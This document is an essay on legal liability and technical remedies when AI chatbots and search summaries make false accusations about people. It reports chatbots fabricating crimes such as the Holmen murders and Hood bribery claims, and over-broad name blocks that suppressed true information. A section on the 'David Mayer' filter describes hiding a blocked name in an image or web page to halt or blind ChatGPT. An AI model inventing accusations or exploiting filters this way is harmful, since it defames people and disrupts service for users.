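In practice, the design-defect test would often lead to the same result as negligence. Dickinson notes that American product liability has moved towards negligence in design cases by requiring a reasonable alternative design. Negligence is somewhat wider because it also covers poor testing and slow handling of complaints.

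Dickinson, who has mainly physical injuries in mind, describes other ways to deal with AI errors that nobody can trace to a particular mistake. One is *res ipsa loquitur*, under which courts presume carelessness when an accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. It fits a surgical pad left inside a patient better than a hallucination, because even a carefully built model produces some false statements.

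He also describes Mihailis Diamantis's proposal that an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all actors, human and AI, doing the same task. If the weights follow each group's share of the work, this test could be very lenient. Suppose human writers make 1 false accusation per 10,000 summaries, AI systems make 5, and AI writes 90% of summaries. The weighted average is 4.6, so a model that makes 4.5 would pass, even though it defames people more than four times as often as human writers do.

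American courts have also been reluctant to treat a publication's content as a defective product. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* describes a case in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the publisher because it feared that liability would inhibit people from sharing ideas. The ruling is a serious obstacle to a product-liability claim over a chatbot's advice. It matters less to Jane Doe, who would sue for defamation and use the better design only to prove fault. Publishers were already liable for defamation when the mushroom case arose.

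### Arguments for more caution

Law professor Jane Bambauer prefers to start from the duties that older media owe. In an introduction reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she observes that people have always given bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale. According to James (2023), in *Negligent AI Speech*, she concludes that when courts consider tort duties, they should begin by presuming that AI output resembles "Google search results or mass media products."

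Section 230 protects Google's search results from most American defamation claims, but a newspaper can be liable to a private person for a negligent falsehood. An operator whose model composed the sentence is more like the newspaper. If that comparison holds, Bambauer's presumption would leave Jane Doe with a negligence claim.

Volokh gives practical reasons for caution about liability in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. Every claim would be expensive to defend, even those the companies won. Jurors might conclude that even the best possible design was unreasonable because it had produced a libel. Insurers might refuse cover, and while the richest companies could survive without it, newcomers might not. To be safe, companies would limit what their models generate about real people, so users would lose accurate information as well.

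He also makes a constitutional argument. The Supreme Court allowed negligence claims by private individuals because it reasoned that false statements of fact have no constitutional value, but it had individual news stories in mind. A reporter can check one story with extra care and knows when its subject is a senator, whereas an AI company has to design for every question at once. Volokh doubted in 2023 that a model could reliably tell public figures from private ones, so precautions meant to protect private people might also make answers about politicians less informative. That doubt is somewhat weaker now, since a system that searches the web can at least recognise a senator.

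Volokh rebuts much of his own argument about cost and innovation. He notes that carmakers could raise the same objections, yet the law holds them liable for bad designs, partly to push them towards safer ones. He concedes that physical safety may deserve more protection than reputation, and calls the choice hard. Goldberg is more worried about too little liability. He notes that the technology industry obtained Section 230 after only a hint of legal danger, and expects it to seek similar protection if courts start awarding large damages.

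Peter Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that a chatbot has no rights of its own and that its answers express neither its maker's thoughts nor its user's, so they are nobody's protected speech. By contrast, the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) argues that engineers' choices of training data and guardrails are expressive. If that is right, a judge who orders a different design may be regulating speech. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* raises the same concern and argues that courts should set a high bar for liability, though it would still have them consider whether a company took reasonable precautions against foreseeable risks.

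Defamation law applies even to protected speech, so the dispute matters less for a false statement about Jane Doe than for other AI output. It matters more for the remedy, because damages for one false sentence leave the company free to choose its own precautions, while an order to stop using quotation marks would affect millions of accurate answers.

### Moffatt v Air Canada and the duty to the user

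A Canadian case did not settle the standard of care, though some commentators cite it as if it had. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page with a rule against applying after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund.

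In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

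The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in giving it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The duty came from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer.

Jane Doe has no such relationship with the operator and did not rely on the summary. The client who believed it is in Moffatt's position. If he paid more for another architect, he might try to claim the difference, but he would have to show that the operator owed him a duty and that trusting a search summary was reasonable. Doe's own claim is for the damage to her reputation with him.

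Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders treat the Air Canada case as a precedent for the German ruling on AI summaries, according to a note by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Both decisions do hold a company responsible for its software's output. But a tribunal's finding about a customer does not create a duty to strangers. It also gives little guidance on what counts as careful design, because Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked.

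### The right to accurate data

European data-protection law gives individuals a claim that does not depend on defamation. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that is not. Individuals can demand correction or erasure and claim compensation for damage. Binns and Edwards think these rights may protect people better than libel law, which focuses on damages rather than prevention. However, researchers are still working out how to alter what a model has learned.

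The best-known complaints come from noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it in response to certain prompts.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to consider a fine. The group argued that a small disclaimer does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, OpenAI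 replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved with web search.

Holmen typed the question himself, so a defamation claim would need evidence that somebody else had read the answer. The duty of accuracy has the advantage of not requiring this evidence. But noyb also objects to false data that remains inside the model after the model stops repeating it in answers, and it is much harder to say what correcting that data would involve.

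A regulator first has to decide whether a hallucination is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen should succeed on that test, because ChatGPT presented the murders it invented as fact. A false statement can still be personal data, since otherwise the right to correct inaccurate data would never apply.

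Data protection complaints move slowly. The April 2024 complaint began in Austria, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending after two years and five months, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ireland now has Holmen's complaint too, Jansen reports. Italy fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024 over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, so the decision gives little guidance on how accurate a chatbot must be.

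### Europe's new product-liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive continued to apply only to products marketed before that date, so neither law covered a product launched that day. A correction published in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

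Parts of the directive could help victims of AI errors. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

But reputational loss does not count as damage under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Article 6 covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. According to the preamble, purely economic losses and privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore would not cover the cost of Jane Doe's lost clients, and a defamed company could not use it at all, because it protects only natural persons.

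She might have an argument if the accusation made her ill, since personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. However, the preamble classes AI systems as products but excludes information. The operator would therefore argue that a sentence harmed her, and she would reply that defective software produced it. The directive does not clearly resolve that dispute, but it leaves national defamation law and the GDPR untouched, so she could still bring claims under either.

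The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof in national claims based on fault. Among other things, it would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. That could have helped people bring claims for harm to their reputation where national law allowed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

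## Can a false statement be kept from coming back?

Most people who complain about a search suggestion or a chatbot's answer want the statement gone for good. An operator can usually come close to that with a suggestion, because it only has to keep a few words off a list. But a language model writes a new answer each time someone asks, so deleting one answer doesn't keep the next from repeating the claim. Operators can make a false claim rarer in several ways, but only keeping the model from mentioning the person at all comes close to stopping it.

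### Removing a suggestion

Besides its rule on named individuals, Google bars suggestions that accuse individuals or groups of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established evidence. This could help a company, which the rule on individuals does not cover, although Google might not consider "scam" a serious enough accusation. On YouTube, staff review reported suggestions but do not automatically remove them, according to Google's *Report a YouTube search prediction*. Legal complaints go through a separate form.

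A removal can also be incomplete, even though Google's policy covers close variants, because autocomplete generates new suggestions after every keystroke. In 2014 a German businessman asked Google to stop suggesting "fraud" and "suspected fraud" with certain search terms. Google made some changes, but the suggestions came back when a user typed the first search word and then the letter "b", as in "Betrug" (fraud). On 26 November the Cologne Regional Court banned the suggestions, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros or up to six months' detention for a breach. This account, which comes from his lawyers at LHR, is good evidence of how a block can fail. The order was not yet final and gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how thorough the law requires a block to be.

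Jane Doe, the architect, could check for this fault in a few minutes by typing her name alone and then with each letter of the alphabet, 27 lists in all. She should also try misspellings and the reverse order, since the Taiwanese doctor's suggestion survived with an extra space. An engineer could block most variants by removing every suggestion that contains both her name and "fraud". If she gave a lecture on fraud, this would also remove "jane doe fraud lecture", but that is a small loss.

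### One answer in a thousand

A chatbot can make the same accusation in many ways. It might write that Jane Doe was convicted of fraud, that she served time for deceiving a client, or that she lost her licence after a criminal trial. Google's AI Overviews may also give a correct answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times report. The Munich judges had this variation in mind when they refused to assume that two overviews had disappeared permanently.

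Suppose an operator has tried to remove a false claim about Jane Doe, but it still appears in 0.1% of answers about her. If people ask 5,000 independent questions about her, each answer has a 99.9% chance of omitting the claim, so the chance that all of them omit it is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. The claim therefore has about a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once.

| Share of answers with the false claim | Chance of at least one appearance in 5,000 answers | Average number of appearances | Clean test answers needed to be 95% sure the share is no higher |
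|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 50 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 0.5 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.05 | About 300,000 |

If the operator reduces the share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, 45 fewer people read the accusation. That helps Jane Doe considerably, but the operator would still almost certainly breach an order never to repeat the accusation. The last column shows how hard it is to prove that a fix has worked, since even after 300 clean answers in a row, the claim could still reach dozens of people.

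Real questions are not fully independent. An operator may store an answer and show it to many users, and similar questions may trigger the same mistake. The false claim would then appear in clusters, so it would be more likely never to appear, but more people would see it if it did.

### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A hard-coded filter checked the model's output before the user saw it. If it found one of the names, ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat.

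Hood is the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as going to prison for bribery. He gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and the filter on his name was probably the first. Turley is a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal, citing a Washington Post article that never existed. He had not sued, and he told 404 Media for *Not Just David Mayer* that OpenAI had never contacted him. OpenAI did not explain its list of blocked names, so the link between complaints about false statements and the blocks is only an inference. Zittrain had no obvious reason to be on the list, and ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

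The block worked every time Ars Technica tried it in ChatGPT. But the filter was separate from the model, so developers who used OpenAI's models directly could still get answers about all these people, and another company's product might have repeated the story about Hood. A filter that looks for an exact name also misses descriptions such as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire". Binns and Edwards expect that more sophisticated filters will still block both too little and too much.

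Blocking names also affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Many people are called David Mayer, and a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list while the block was in place. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that the name was blocked because of a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant. If so, a block meant to protect one man from being confused with another affected everyone who shared his name. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block.

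The filter also gave outsiders a way to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, who worked for Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

The block removed the false statement about Hood, but it also kept ChatGPT's output from including the true one, that he had exposed the bribery. Alexander Hanff rejected a similar solution. He had asked OpenAI to erase his data after finding that ChatGPT was generating claims that he was dead. OpenAI apparently put a filter on his name, and he replied that it should delete two of its models entirely. Binns and Edwards doubt that OpenAI deleted them. A name filter suits someone who wants no mention at all, but it would hurt an architect who depends on clients finding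 her.

### Checking each claim against its source

The operator of an AI search summary can check the text against the pages the program fetched. Fetching pages seems to reduce errors even without this check. In Google's tests, its Gemini 3 model gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and Google says AI Overviews are more accurate because they search first.

The best public measurement of AI Overviews comes from the startup Oumi, which tested them for The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Oumi used one AI model to check whether each overview answered the question correctly and another to compare every claim in the overview with the passages it cited.

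The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3. But among the correct ones, 37% in October and 56% in February made at least one claim that the cited pages did not fully support. In February only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the cited passages supported 67% of individual claims.

Oumi calls the other third of claims hallucinated, but an unsupported claim may be true and come from the model's training or from a page it did not cite. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection matters more here, because a 9% error rate on trivia questions cannot be used to estimate how often overviews defame people, for example by accusing someone of a crime.

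The study shows that a company can automatically compare thousands of overviews with their sources. If Google deleted every unsupported claim, it would lose about a third of the text in such answers, much of it harmless. It could instead limit the check to damaging claims about named people and companies, like those in the Munich case.

Other examples from the Miami Herald's report show that checking an answer against its source catches only some errors. An overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to a page that listed him among the members. Comparing the answer with that page would have exposed the error. But when a journalist, Thomas Germain, published a fake blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, Google's AI repeated the claim a day later. A check would have missed this error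 because the answer matched its source. Someone could plant a false accusation against Jane Doe in the same way.

The checking model's reliability is also unclear. Oumi, which sells tools for building such models, checked 25 accurate overviews by hand and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That sample is small, and accurate overviews are a poor test of how many false accusations the model would miss.

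Google also shows a warning under each overview: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." The warning is easy to add and may make some readers more sceptical, but those who check the linked pages will often find that they do not establish whether the statement is true.

### Teaching a model to say it does not know

A chatbot that has fetched no pages can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this. Its test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics penalises wrong answers but not refusals (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The models work from memory, without search tools (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

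*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* defines Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This means that when the model did not produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were false. The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

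A low rate can come at a price. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives both the accuracy and the hallucination rate of two models, so we can work out what happened to every 1,000 questions. (Argon's rate on that version was 15%, so figures from the two versions should not be mixed.)

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
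| Correct answers | 500 | 630 |
| Wrong answers | About 75 | About 190 |
| No answer | About 425 | About 180 |

A user who wants as many right answers as possible would choose GPT-6 Astra. Jane Doe would rather people asked Argon about her, since a refusal does her no harm. These interests don't have to conflict. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. But the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, so an operator cannot assume that each release will be more cautious than the last.

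The test covers business, the humanities and other general subjects, but not accusations against private people. It also does not apply directly to a chatbot that searches the web before answering.

Operators can also instruct a model to decline when it lacks evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. With two of them, the instruction alone eliminated answers that the model should have withheld. With the third, GPT-3.5-turbo, the rate of such answers was 6% with the instruction alone and 4% after the researchers added a second safeguard. The first two models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered.

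The results are encouraging, but 50 questions are far too few to show that a false claim about Jane Doe won't come back. If the claim appears in one answer in 1,000, a test of that size has a 95% chance of missing it.

### Changing what the model has learned

Filters and instructions leave the model itself unchanged, but Binns and Edwards describe ways to change it. An operator could retrain the model without certain documents, which is effective but expensive. "Machine unlearning" is meant to remove the influence of those documents without retraining from scratch. In the studies they cite, which date from 2024 or earlier, unlearning made models worse at other tasks, and the damage grew with the amount to be forgotten. Binns and Edwards expect performance to suffer seriously if hundreds of thousands of people asked to be forgotten, although they note that most experiments test whether a model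 has forgotten a document, not a person.

Unlearning is also poorly suited to many hallucinations. No document in the training data contained the claim that Jane Doe pleaded guilty to fraud, so there is nothing to unlearn. Removing the accurate pages about her might even make the problem worse, because the model would have less information about her.

A method called knowledge editing looks more promising for Jane Doe. Researchers led by Meng found where a model stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed the numbers that encoded them. The edit also worked when they described the tower without naming it, and they later reported inserting tens of thousands of facts into a model. An operator might insert the fact that Doe testified at John Roe's trial. But it cannot insert a denial of every crime a model might invent, and edits can make the model less accurate on other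 subjects.

An edit also applies to only one model. Artificial Analysis noted that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. After such a replacement, the operator would have to check whether the correction still worked in the new model.

### Removing too much

An operator that deletes whatever draws a complaint would let the builder John Roe hide his real fraud conviction by claiming that it is false, although people about to hire him have good reason to know about it. Techdirt describes ChatGPT's name blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. Zittrain, whose own name was on the list, had earlier criticised the European right to be forgotten because "the incentives are clearly lopsided" towards removal, according to *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer?*

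Automatic checks can block true statements that nobody has complained about. Suppose a company's AI summaries contain 100,000 accusations against named people, of which 1,000 are false. A checking program that blocks 90% of the false accusations and 2% of the true ones would block 900 false accusations and 1,980 true ones. Even a fairly accurate program can therefore block more true accusations than false ones, because most of the accusations it checks are true. The company could reduce this loss by showing a quotation from the source instead of deleting the accusation.

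Source pages also help identify complaints made in bad faith. If Roe complains about an AI summary, an employee can open the newspaper report, see that a jury convicted him and reject the complaint. If Jane Doe complains, the same report shows that her complaint is correct. An employee who has only the suggestion "john roe fraud" or an unsourced chatbot answer has to investigate, which takes longer than deleting the text.

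Binns and Edwards propose a proportionality test for requests that an operator cannot fully satisfy without badly damaging its model. The outcome would depend on how serious the harm is and what kind of error the model made. A false claim that someone was convicted of murder would justify damage to the model that a wrong date of birth would not. The test is sensible, but it requires the operator to make another decision about someone it knows nothing about.

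### What a court could order and check

| Measure | Could an order describe it precisely? | How could someone check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a suggested phrase | Yes | Type the name, then add each letter | New variants |
| Block a name in a chatbot | Yes | Ask about the person | Suppresses true information and affects namesakes |
| Never repeat a false statement | Yes, if it covers rewordings | Ask repeatedly | Clean answers never prove full compliance |
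| Compare accusations with cited pages | Fairly precisely | Open the links, and inspect the operator's test records | Repeats errors in the sources |
| Decline to make accusations without a source | Fairly precisely | Use an agreed set of questions | Refuses some questions it could answer |
| Show a warning | Yes | Look at the screen | The statement stays up |
| Edit the model or make it unlearn | Not easily | Ask repeatedly, and again after each new release | May damage other answers |

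The measures that are easiest to verify are not always the most useful. Anyone can see whether a warning appears or a name is blocked, but a warning does too little to stop a false statement, and blocking a name usually suppresses too much. A list of forbidden words, like the one in India, is also easy to check, but a model can accuse someone of fraud without using the word "fraud".

An order never to repeat a statement lets the operator choose the method, and the operator knows its own system best. One screenshot can prove a breach. Such an order is harder to apply when the operator has done everything reasonable and the claim still appears once in 5,000 answers. German courts can deal with this when they enforce an injunction because they fine a company only if it was at fault, so the operator's checks would matter even though the order did not mention them.

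If a judge wanted to order a specific precaution for AI summaries, the best choice would be comparing each summary with its sources. The order could require the operator to withhold any accusation of a crime or dishonesty against the claimant unless a cited page makes it. The claimant could check compliance by opening the links, without access to the model. For a chatbot, an order could require it to have a source before making any such accusation.

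To test either precaution, the parties could agree on a set of questions and how many times to ask them. If the false claim did not appear in 3,000 answers, that would be good evidence that it appears in no more than about 1 in 1,000 answers to questions like those in the test. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.
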